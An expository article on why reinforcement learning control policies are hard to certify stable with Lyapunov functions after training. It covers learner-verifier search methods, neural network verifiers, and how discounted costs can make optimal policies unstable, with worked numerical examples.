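# Why reinforcement learning policies resist Lyapunov certification after training

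## What does a Lyapunov certificate prove about a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for controlling a system, through trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to make robots walk, balance and handle objects. A policy that works in simulation may still fail from a state that nobody tried, so control engineers would like to prove its behavior with a Lyapunov function. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced these functions in 1892 as a way to prove that a moving system settles at a given point, without solving its equations of motion. Finding such a proof after training is often hard, even for a policy that has passed every test.

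### The closed loop and its equilibrium

Take a system that moves in discrete steps:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, which for a pendulum means its angle and its angular velocity. The action uₜ is whatever the motor does at that step, and the function f, the dynamics, gives the next state. A policy π maps each state to an action, uₜ = π(xₜ). With the policy in place there is nothing left to choose, and the system becomes

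xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) = g(xₜ)

The map g is the closed loop. Once the starting state is known, g fixes the whole trajectory.

An equilibrium is a state x* at which the closed loop stays once it is there, so that g(x*) = x*. Measuring the state from the goal puts the equilibrium at zero. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of zero stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to zero. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability. If a pendulum policy responds to even a slight push with a full turn before coming to rest at the top, the state converges, but the equilibrium is not stable because the pendulum first moves far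 away from it.

### The conditions and why they suffice

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every state x other than 0

The last of these is the decrease condition. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. Any function that meets the conditions will do, even if it isn't a physical energy. Some textbook definitions require only that V never increase. That weaker condition is enough to prove stability but not convergence, so "Lyapunov function" here always means the strict version.

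Suppose the conditions hold at every state of a closed, bounded region X around the goal, such as a box. Choose a level c > 0 low enough that V is at least c at every state outside X that the closed loop can reach from X in one step, and let S be the set of states in X where V is below c. From any state in S, V does not rise at the next step, so the next state also has a value below c. That state therefore cannot lie outside X, so it is in S too, and the trajectory never leaves S. The values of V keep falling along the trajectory, and since they cannot go below zero, they approach some limit. If the limit were positive, the trajectory would stay among states where V is at least that large. Over those states the one-step drop has a smallest size, which is greater than zero because V and g are continuous. V would then eventually fall below zero, which is impossible. So the limit is zero, and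 because V is zero only at the goal, the trajectory converges to the goal. The argument that the trajectory stays in S follows Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, and the argument that the limit is zero follows Bof and colleagues.

The condition on states just outside X matters because a system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the border of X. Suppose X is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, V = x₁² + 0.01x₂², and one step takes the state (0.9, 0) to (0, 5). V falls from 0.81 to 0.25, as required, but the new state is far outside X, where no conditions have been checked.

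The choice of S also determines how much of the state space the proof covers. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) consider a two-dimensional closed loop whose next state is 0.9 times the current one, with V = x₁² + x₂² and the same square. Earlier methods used the largest sublevel set of V (the states where V is below a chosen value) that fits inside the square. Here that is the disc of radius 1, about 79% of the square's area. But every state in the square leads to another state in the square, so the proof covers the whole square.

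The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. S always lies inside this region and may be much smaller. The certificate does not prove whether the closed loop converges from a state outside S.

An asymptotically stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function V under mild conditions, but none of this gives a method for finding it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes building one as hard work that requires skill and experience. It reports that much of the research on adaptive control (the design of controllers that adjust themselves while running) has gone into building such functions, in thousands of papers over three decades.

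### An example with one number

Suppose the state is a position x on a line, the dynamics are f(x, u) = x + u, and the policy is u = −0.3x. The closed loop is then g(x) = 0.7x. Its only equilibrium is 0, since 0.7x = x has no other solution.

Try V(x) = x². It is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere. For the decrease condition,

V(0.7x) − V(x) = 0.49x² − x² = −0.51x²

which is negative for every x other than 0. So V is a Lyapunov function. Here one can make the checked region as large as one likes, so the region of attraction is the whole line. A trajectory from x = 10 runs as follows:

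| Step | State x | V = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 7 | 49 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 24.01 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 11.76 |
| 4 | 2.401 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 1.681 | 2.82 |

After 20 steps the state is about 0.008. The line of algebra above the table applies to every starting point, not just the one in the table.

The algebra also shows that V falls by 51% at every step. Recent work often builds a rate of decrease into the condition itself. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ > 0, which the example satisfies with κ = 0.51.

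Finding a Lyapunov function V is routine when the closed loop is linear, whatever its dimension. The next state is then a matrix A times the current state, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has absolute value less than 1. If it is stable, a quadratic V always exists and can be found by solving a single linear matrix equation. Reinforcement learning policies are almost never linear, so this method rarely applies to them.

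### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

At each step of training the program observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward r. It tries to make the discounted return large:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Control engineers usually state the same objective in terms of costs, which are negative rewards, and minimize the total.

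A policy's value function gives the discounted total reward or cost from each starting state. In the example above, with a cost of x² per step, it is x²/(1 − 0.49γ), or about 194 from x = 10 when γ = 0.99. Most systems have no such formula, so the program has to estimate the values from experience. In the widely used actor-critic methods, one neural network (the critic) estimates the value of actions, and training shifts a second network (the actor, which is the policy) towards actions with better estimated values.

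During training, the program must sometimes try actions that look worse in order to find better ones. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The program can push left, push right or do nothing, and with a certain probability it picks one of these at random. When actions are continuous, the network typically outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, and the program draws the action from it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) points out that at deployment the program uses only the most probable action, so one can treat the policy as a fixed function of the state. That function is the π in the closed loop above.

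The policy π is often a ReLU network. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and, except in the last layer, applies ReLU to every component. The policy −0.3x can be written this way as −0.3·ReLU(x) + 0.3·ReLU(−x), where only the first unit is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative. In general, each combination of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of states, and within that region the network is a linear function plus a constant. A real policy has many more units and regions than this example.

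This procedure does not require an equilibrium, let alone a stable one. Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics in their table of methods and closed-loop guarantees. The designer can choose a reward that encourages stability, and the cart's reward does favour a slow, upright pole. Vernade and colleagues similarly say that the objective does not encode stability, so the designer has to include it through the costs.

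### An average against a claim about every state

Researchers usually judge a policy by its average return. They draw starting states at random, run an episode of fixed length from each, and average the total rewards. If 1,000 such episodes all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of episodes drawn the same way would fail. But this is weak evidence about starting states that are rarely or never drawn, and it doesn't prove that the policy will succeed from any particular untested state.

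A test doesn't show what happens after the episode ends. If a closed loop's deviation from the goal starts at 0.001 and grows by 1% per step, it is about 0.007 after 200 steps, too small to noticeably affect most rewards. After 1,000 steps it is about 21. A test that stops at step 200 would give this closed loop a nearly perfect score.

If V meets the conditions on X, then every trajectory that starts in S converges, even if its starting state was unlikely in training, and this guarantee has no time limit. For this reason, Li and colleagues hold that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot supply. A single state that violates the decrease condition invalidates the proof, even if the policy would have recovered from there. According to Vernade and colleagues, control researchers have traditionally expected a new method to come with a proof, while reinforcement learning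 researchers have expected a good score on a shared benchmark.

A Lyapunov certificate does not replace the policy's score, because it does not show that the policy runs efficiently or, unless the condition includes a rate, that it converges quickly. It also holds only for the dynamics f used in the proof. In an experiment by Vernade and colleagues, a policy for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints, learned to run within about 200,000 training steps. When they later halved the damping in the joints, its performance dropped drastically. A proof for the original damping would not have carried over to the new dynamics either. Some versions of the Lyapunov conditions allow for bounded disturbances, but they typically guarantee only convergence to a neighbourhood of the goal, whose size depends on the size of the disturbance.

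### Why anyone would certify after training

An alternative is to train the policy and the certificate together, and Dawson and colleagues survey a large literature that does so. Wherever the decrease condition fails, joint training can change the policy as well as V, whereas post hoc certification can change only V.

People accept the handicap of certifying a fixed policy for practical reasons. Often the policy already works well. Training it may have taken millions of simulated steps and much tuning of the reward, and retraining it with a stability requirement could make it perform worse. In other cases the policy belongs to someone else, and a customer or safety assessor may receive a finished network without access to the training code or the right to alter the weights. Any change would also produce a different policy from the one in service. Long and colleagues work in this setting when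 they take policies already trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and look for a certificate for each.

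## How does the search work when the policy may not change?

Fixing the policy also fixes the closed loop g, so the only unknown is the Lyapunov function V. Most methods search for V by alternating between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner fits a candidate V to a finite set of sampled states. The verifier then either proves that the candidate meets the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a region or returns a counterexample, a state where the candidate violates one of them. The learner adds the counterexample to its samples and fits again. This scheme comes from software verification, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

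### Choosing and fitting a candidate

The search starts from a family of functions. The simplest useful family is the quadratics, V(x) = xᵀPx, where the learner chooses the entries of the symmetric matrix P. Sublevel sets of a quadratic are ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions), so a quadratic certifies little of a region of attraction with a very different shape. The sublevel sets of higher-degree polynomials and neural networks can take more varied shapes. Networks also grow more slowly with the number of state variables. Dawson and colleagues point out that a polynomial of degree d in n state variables has on the order of nᵈ terms, while the first layer of a network grows only in proportion to n.

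Choosing the right family of functions satisfies the first two Lyapunov conditions before training begins. Suppose φ is a ReLU network and V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0). This V is zero at the goal, but close to the goal it is usually linear, so it is positive on one side and negative on the other. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) fix this by adding the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx, where R is a matrix for which Rx is zero only when x is zero. If R is large enough, V is positive around the goal. Yang and colleagues also take the absolute value of φ(x) − φ(0), which makes V positive everywhere except at the goal, whatever the network's weights are.

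That leaves the decrease condition. With samples x₁, …, x_N and adjustable weights θ, the learner minimizes

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, V_θ(g(xᵢ)) − (1 − κ)V_θ(xᵢ))

Each term is zero if V falls by at least the fraction κ at that sample, and otherwise equals the shortfall. If the family doesn't guarantee positivity, the learner needs a second penalty for states where V is too small, because V = 0 everywhere would otherwise give zero loss. Gradient descent changes only θ, not the policy's weights inside g.

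A loss of zero means the condition holds at the samples. Dawson and colleagues call this statistical evidence of validity, which a verifier can then turn into a proof.

### The loop on a small example

For example, suppose a system with two state variables moves from (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂ + u) in one step. If the trained policy is u = −0.5x₂, the closed loop sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂). The candidate Lyapunov functions have the form V = x₁² + wx₂², where the search chooses the weight w.

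| Round | w | Counterexample | Next state | V before and after | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1 and 1.25 | w > 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | (0.67, 1) | (1.33, 0.5) | 1.94 and 2.15 | w > 1.78 |
| 3 | 2 | none | | | |

In round 3, V changes by −0.5(x₂ − x₁)² − 0.25x₁² over one step. This is negative at every state except the goal, so the search ends with a proof. Round 2 shows why the verifier is necessary. With w = 1.5, V falls at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a learner with only those two samples would compute a loss of zero for a wrong candidate.

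Larger searches don't always find a certificate. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, found that one counterexample often gives the learner too little information, so their software adds a cloud of random points around it and also follows the gradient towards worse violations. The procedure still isn't guaranteed to stop. They ran each benchmark ten times from different random weights and, for most kinds of certificate, stopped after 25 rounds. Several of the benchmarks have no control input, so they pose the same problem as certifying a fixed policy. On two of these, with two and three state variables, the search for a Lyapunov function succeeded every time. On another, which required the certificate to cover a prescribed set of starting states, it succeeded in five of the ten runs. All ten runs used the same system,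 so the failures came from the search.

The learner can also overfit to the counterexamples. Dai and colleagues, who trained the policy and certificate together, compared the loop above with a method that skips the sample set and directly reduces the single worst violation. On a pendulum, the loop took 8 seconds and the other method took 224. On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, the loop had not finished after five days, while the other method took about 66 hours. They suspect that the loop removed violations at the collected states but caused new ones elsewhere, though they call the comparison inconclusive.

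### What each verifier has to bound

A verifier has to show that V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) never exceeds zero on a region with infinitely many states. The four common kinds of verifier use different methods, and each has its own difficulty near the goal, where both terms shrink to zero and leave almost no margin.

Satisfiability solvers take a logical formula about real numbers and either find values that make it true or prove that there are none. Here the formula describes a state in the region that breaks a Lyapunov condition. The solver Z3 accepts only polynomials, while dReal also accepts sines, exponentials and the smooth activation functions of some neural networks. dReal bounds the formula's expressions over smaller and smaller boxes of states, with a small numerical tolerance. If it finds no violation, the proof is sound, but a state that it returns may only come close to violating the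 condition, so the loop can continue even when the candidate is valid. Users of dReal normally exclude a small ball around the goal from the checked region.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) reports that such solvers scale poorly for discrete-time systems. For these systems, the formula contains V(f(x, π(x))), with the policy nested inside the dynamics and the dynamics inside V.

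**Mixed-integer programming.** This is optimization in which some variables may take only whole values. A ReLU unit with input y and output z = max(0, y) fits the format exactly. If y is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number h, four linear inequalities and one variable β, equal to 0 or 1, describe the unit:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ hβ, z ≤ y − l(1 − β)

When β = 1, these constraints force z = y, and when β = 0, they force z = 0. Because the constraints include the bounds l and h, the verifier needs those bounds for every unit before it starts. It then maximizes the violation over the region to find the worst counterexample. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

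The dynamics must also be piecewise linear. Dai and colleagues met this requirement by replacing the physics with a ReLU network trained to imitate it, so their proofs apply to the network. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the network was inaccurate enough that V sometimes rose along trajectories of the original model, although all of them reached the goal. Wu and colleagues avoided this approximation by enclosing the true dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds.

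**Bound propagation with branching.** The program α,β-CROWN starts with a box of states and bounds each operation in the calculation above and below by linear functions. Combining these gives an upper bound on the violation over the whole box. If that bound is zero or less, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. For a ReLU unit with inputs from −1 to 1, the upper line passes through 0.5 at input zero, where the true output is 0. With inputs from −0.1 to 0.1, it passes through 0.05. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the program needs the tightest bounds.

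**Grids with a Lipschitz constant.** If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its value changes by at most Lτ between two states a distance τ apart. Suppose every state lies within τ of some grid point, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the one-step change V(g(x)) − V(x). If that change is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative everywhere. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, where g(x) = 0.7x and V = x², the change is −0.51x², and L = 1.02 on the interval from −1 to 1. With τ = 0.001, the grid check succeeds only where 0.51x² > 0.00102, which excludes every state within about 0.045 of the goal. Halving that distance requires a grid four times as fine. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a spacing of 0.01 and the same interval for each variable, the grid needs 201 points for one variable and about 66 trillion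 for six.

All four verifiers are slow compared with a training step, so later work uses them sparingly. Wu and colleagues first look for counterexamples by following the gradient of the violation, and run the full verifier only when that search finds none. Yang and colleagues use gradient search throughout training and verify once at the end.

### What the search loses

At a counterexample x, V(g(x)) is too large compared with V(x). Because the policy is fixed, the next state g(x) can't change, so the learner can only raise V at x or lower it at g(x). Either repair can create violations at other states. If V rises at x, for example, it may also have to rise at every state that leads to x, and at the states that lead to those. A certificate has to rank the states along each trajectory in the order the closed loop visits them. If the policy takes a roundabout route to the goal, V needs an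 equally complicated shape, and a simple family of functions may not contain one.

Joint training can also remove a violation by changing the policy. In round 2 of the example above, it could keep w = 1.5 and change the action at (0.67, 1) from −0.5 to −1. The next state would then be (1.33, 0), and V would fall from 1.94 to 1.78.

Joint training can also build properties into the policy that make certification easier. Dai and colleagues subtract the network's output at the goal and add the action that holds the system there, so the goal is an equilibrium by construction. A policy trained for reward alone may not have that property. Yang and colleagues penalize large weights in both the policy and V, because networks that change less steeply are easier to bound. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Shi, Li and colleagues train both networks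 to make the verifier's bounds small. They argue that training on individual counterexamples leaves networks for which these bounds are loose, even when no counterexample remains. When the policy is fixed, the learner can apply such measures only to V and cannot reduce the looseness that comes from the policy.

### What the search gains

Fixing the policy can make the search convex. Suppose V₁ and V₂ both satisfy the decrease condition for the same closed loop, so that V₁(g(x)) < V₁(x) and V₂(g(x)) < V₂(x) at every state. Averaging the two inequalities shows that (V₁ + V₂)/2 satisfies the condition too, and the same holds for any weighted average. If the family of candidate functions contains all such averages, its valid certificates form a convex set, with no disconnected regions where a search could get stuck.

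To use this, write the candidate as a weighted sum of fixed functions, V(x) = w₁b₁(x) + … + w_m b_m(x). Quadratics and polynomials both have this form. At a sampled state x, the decrease condition becomes

w₁[b₁(g(x)) − b₁(x)] + … + w_m[b_m(g(x)) − b_m(x)] < 0

Since g is known, every bracket is a number, so the condition is linear in the weights. Each counterexample adds one more linear inequality, as in the last column of the table above. Standard solvers reliably handle thousands of such inequalities.

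In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues used this fact to build a complete method for finding quadratic certificates for fixed ReLU policies. Their learner keeps track of all matrices P that satisfy the inequalities collected so far and proposes the analytic centre of that set, the point that maximizes the product of the margins to all the constraints. A mixed-integer verifier checks the proposal. If it finds a counterexample, this gives a new inequality that rules out the proposed P and every other matrix that violates it. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) applies the same method to systems that switch between different dynamics. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop finds a certificate in finitely many rounds if the set of valid certificates has any volume. The loop can also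 end by showing that the family contains no certificate, but the policy may still be stable.

This structure is lost if the policy may also change, because the weights of V then multiply quantities that depend on the policy. In continuous time, if the action enters the dynamics linearly, each constraint contains products of one unknown from V and one from the policy, so the problem is bilinear. In discrete time, V is evaluated at the next state, which depends on the policy, so the products can be of higher degree. For example, suppose that at the state (1, 1) the action u leads to (u, 2 − u), and again V = x₁² + wx₂².

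- With u = 0.5 and w = 0.5, V falls from 1.5 to 1.375.
- With u = 1.5 and w = 2, V falls from 3 to 2.75.
- Halfway between them, with u = 1 and w = 1.25, the next state is (1, 1) again and V doesn't fall at all.

Two valid pairs of policy and certificate can thus have an invalid pair between them. Dawson and colleagues note the same limitation in sum-of-squares programming, a classical method that proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. The search is convex for a certificate or a policy alone, but not for both together.

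If V is a neural network, its output is not linear in its weights, so the loss has local minima even with the policy fixed. The learner can search exhaustively only if the user chooses a more rigid family of functions for V.

A fixed policy can also be compared with a second policy that is known to be stable but is slow to compute. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use mixed-integer programming to find the largest difference between the two policies' actions. If that difference is small enough, the fixed policy is stable too. This method suits a network trained to imitate the stable policy, but a policy that learned a different solution to the task may differ too much from any stable policy available.

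### Two early searches

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) learned a certificate for a given policy in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright with limited torque, so past a certain angle it falls and can't recover. The policy was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear rule that minimizes a quadratic cost for a linear approximation of the dynamics. They clipped its output at the torque limit. The certificate was a network with three layers of 64 units, built so that V is zero only at the goal.

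Their method treats the problem as classification, with states inside the region of attraction labelled safe. It begins with a small certified sublevel set and simulates states just outside it. States that enter the certified set within a fixed number of steps count as safe, because they are then sure to converge. Training reshapes V to include these states, with a penalty wherever V fails to decrease. A grid check with a Lipschitz constant then finds the new largest certified set. After 18 updates, the certified set's share of the true region, estimated by simulating a grid of starting states, was approaching 1. The standard quadratic certificate for LQR covered less, as did a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial, which could not account for the clipping.

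The certified set is not guaranteed to grow, and it sometimes shrank between updates, usually because the decrease condition had failed close to the goal. Wu and colleagues class this work among methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. That description fits the variant that Richards and colleagues propose for dynamics estimated from data, but it seems too harsh for the grid check itself, which is a proof wherever it succeeds with a correct Lipschitz constant and known dynamics.

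Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the policy and the certificate together. They worked in continuous time, where the decrease condition requires V to have a negative time derivative. The policy was linear and initialized to the LQR solution, V was a neural network, and they used dReal to search for counterexamples. For a pendulum, they obtained a V that is valid at all states within distance 6 of the goal, except in a disc of radius 0.2 around it. The fixed LQR policy with its quadratic certificate gave an ellipse 6 long and 0.1 wide, and a sum-of-squares certificate gave one 1.75 long and 1.2 wide. Across four systems, they reported an enlargement of 300% to 600% relative to LQR.

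The conditions hold within a radius of 6, but the region of attraction is only the largest sublevel set inside it. The LQR ellipse is so thin that a region three times its size would still be tiny. The comparison probably uses the larger region that LQR gives if the error of the linear approximation is ignored, which Chang and colleagues mention. Most importantly, the gain can't all be credited to joint training, because their method changed the policy and also replaced a quadratic certificate with a network. Richards and colleagues had already enlarged the certified region of a fixed LQR policy by changing only the certificate.

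### What later verifiers changed

These early results covered small systems and linear policies. For their two larger systems, Chang and colleagues had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, and Yang and colleagues mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems when the method is used with more than two state variables. Mixed-integer verifiers made it possible to verify ReLU policies, and bound propagation then sped up verification on larger systems. Yang and colleagues timed both verifiers on policy-certificate pairs trained with Wu and colleagues' method.

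| System | State variables | Mixed-integer verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Most of α,β-CROWN's time on the pendulum is start-up. For the aircraft, Yang and colleagues found that the original verification code had skipped parts of the region. To keep the timing comparison fair, they checked only the parts that the original code had checked. But after they corrected the code, the original training method no longer produced a verified policy.

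Yang and colleagues also certified larger regions for the same pendulum and path-tracking networks, without retraining them. Earlier methods required the decrease condition to hold throughout a box, even at states outside the set they ended up certifying. Yang and colleagues require it only inside the certified set, and they also choose a larger set, as described in the previous section. Neither change alters the network, so both apply directly to a fixed policy.

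The next large gain is harder to get with a fixed policy. Shi and colleagues trained both the policy and V to make verification easier. On a planar quadrotor with six state variables, this cut verification from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and certified a region 16 times as large. Even then, α,β-CROWN had to examine about 154 million boxes. Their largest system has eight variables, including errors in the estimated state, and they warn that verification may fail after training, especially in higher dimensions. Their remedy is to continue training, but if the policy is fixed, this can improve only V.

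## Can a policy be optimal for its discounted reward and still be unstable?

Discounting can make an unstable policy optimal, and it also undermines the most obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, the policy's value function. The searches described so far start with an unknown V, but reinforcement learning usually produces an estimate of the value function, written here as a cost J. If staying at the goal has zero cost and every other state has positive cost, J is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. J then meets the first two Lyapunov conditions, and only the decrease condition remains to be checked.

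### When the value function falls

Let ℓ(x) be the stage cost, which is the cost of one step from x under the policy. The total from x is this cost plus the discounted total from the next state:

J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(g(x))

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Solving it for J(g(x)) and subtracting J(x) gives

J(g(x)) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x)] / γ

Without discounting (γ = 1), J falls by exactly ℓ(x) at each step. Vernade and colleagues point out that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, this makes J a Lyapunov function for the policy that minimizes the total cost. With γ below 1, J falls only where ℓ(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x).

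The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so (1 − γ)J(x) is a weighted average of the present cost and all later ones. J falls if the present cost is above this average, and rises if the present cost is below it, because higher costs are still to come.

Suppose a pendulum's cost depends only on its angle, and the pendulum is passing through the upright position too fast to stop. The present cost is zero but later costs are not, so J rises at this state for every γ below 1. More generally, J can't be a Lyapunov function if the stage cost is zero at some state from which the policy will incur costs later.

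The formula holds for any policy, optimal or not, as long as J is that policy's exact value function. A trained critic only approximates that function. Close to the goal, ℓ and J both shrink towards zero, so even a small error in the critic can be larger than the decrease it should show. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) uses a similar comparison in continuous time. It proves a stability result for systems with random disturbances when, far from the goal, the running cost exceeds the discount rate times the value function by a sufficient margin.

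### An example with one state variable

Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) give an example of an unstable optimal policy in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. For state x and action u, the next state is 2x + u, so the state doubles at every step without any action. The stage cost is x² + u².

For a linear system with next state Ax + Bu and cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the optimal value function is xᵀPx. The matrix P solves the Riccati equation, which de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, write as

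P = γAᵀPA − γ²AᵀPB(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

With A = 2 and B = Q = R = 1, the equation simplifies to γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0. The optimal policy is u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), and the closed loop multiplies the state by 2/(1 + γP) at each step.

| γ | P | Optimal policy | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.56 | −0.78x | 1.22x |
| 1/3 | 3 | −x | x |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | −1.28x | 0.72x |
| 0.75 | 4 | −1.5x | 0.5x |
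| 1 | 4.24 | −1.62x | 0.38x |

The closed loop is stable only for γ above 1/3. At γ = 0.25, the state grows by 22% per step and the cost per step by 49%, but each step counts only a quarter as much as the one before, so the total discounted cost stays finite at 2.56x². The total would be 5x² if the policy sent the state to zero at once with u = −2x, and 2.67x² if it held the state constant with u = −x. The optimal policy lets the state grow because control effort adds to the cost immediately, while most of its benefit comes later and is discounted.

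In this example J = Px² falls exactly when the closed loop is stable, so comparing the full stage cost with (1 − γ)J gives the correct threshold of 1/3. Other published tests are stricter. One that de Brusse and colleagues review leaves out the action cost and requires the state cost alone to exceed (1 − γ)J. At γ = 0.75, P = 4 and the two are equal, since 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the policy passes this test only when γ is above 0.75.

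Postoyan and colleagues' own test, a set of matrix inequalities, needs γ above 0.809. It adds a positive quadratic term to J and requires an inequality to hold for every action, including those the policy would never take. It also uses the undiscounted solution, P = 4.236, instead of the solution for the γ in question. The added term doesn't help in this example, and the bound reduces to 4.236/5.236. But one calculation gives a threshold that covers every larger γ. Long and colleagues lower the threshold to 0.623 by requiring only that a weighted average over two steps decrease.

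### Stable policies whose value function rises

With more than one state variable, J can fail to be a Lyapunov function even though the policy is stable. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) studies a system with two state variables. Its optimal closed loop is stable for γ above about 0.311, but J is a Lyapunov function only for γ above about 0.334. At γ = 0.334, both eigenvalues of the closed loop have absolute value 0.949, so every trajectory converges, but J rises by 0.0027 in one step from the state (0.109, 0.994).

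That gap is narrow, but de Brusse and colleagues give an example where it is very wide. One step takes (x₁, x₂) to

(−0.97x₁ + 2u, 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u)

and the stage cost is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². Their optimal closed loop is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. Without any action the system is already stable, with eigenvalues 0.97 and −0.97. When γ is nearly zero, the optimal policy does almost nothing and leaves it stable. At γ = 0.05, it acts to reduce the cost of the next few steps and pushes the larger eigenvalue up to 1.03. Above 0.12, the policy looks far enough ahead to stabilize the system again. So raising γ a little can make a stable closed loop unstable.

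The value function has more trouble than the policy. At γ = 0.9 the Riccati equation gives a closed loop with eigenvalues 0.31 and −0.11, which is very stable. A trajectory from (1, 0) runs as follows:

| Step | State | Stage cost | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 46.1 |
| 1 | (−0.89, 3.84) | 47.2 | 49.0 |
| 2 | (−0.14, 0.76) | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | (−0.06, 0.29) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A deviation in x₁ adds little to the stage cost at first but produces a deviation almost four times as large in x₂ one step later. At step 0 the stage cost is 2.0, which is less than the 4.6 of (1 − γ)J, so J must rise at the next step. A verifier checking J would therefore return (1, 0) as a counterexample, although the closed loop has almost reached the goal three steps later.

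De Brusse and colleagues compare three tests on this system:

| Test | Values of γ that it certifies |
|---|---|
| The full stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)J | 0.97 to 1 |
| Q + γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP − (1 − γ)P is positive definite | 0.30 to 1 |
| J plus a suitable quadratic term is a Lyapunov function | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

So between 0.12 and 0.97, the policy is stable but J is not a Lyapunov function. Their paper introduces the test in the middle row. They prove it by contradiction, assuming that the closed loop has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more, so the test shows stability without supplying a Lyapunov function. It is never stricter than the test that uses the state cost alone, because the extra term γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP cannot be negative.

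The last test is exact. It requires a symmetric matrix X such that γP + X is positive definite and xᵀ(γP + X)x falls at every step. If the closed loop is stable, some quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀSx exists, and X = S − γP passes the test. Earlier methods lost this exactness by allowing only corrections that are nowhere negative. For a fixed linear policy, solving directly for S is just as easy. The form with X is useful when starting from a learned value function, because it shows that the correction must be able to lower J as well as raise it.

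### When the objective barely distinguishes stable from unstable

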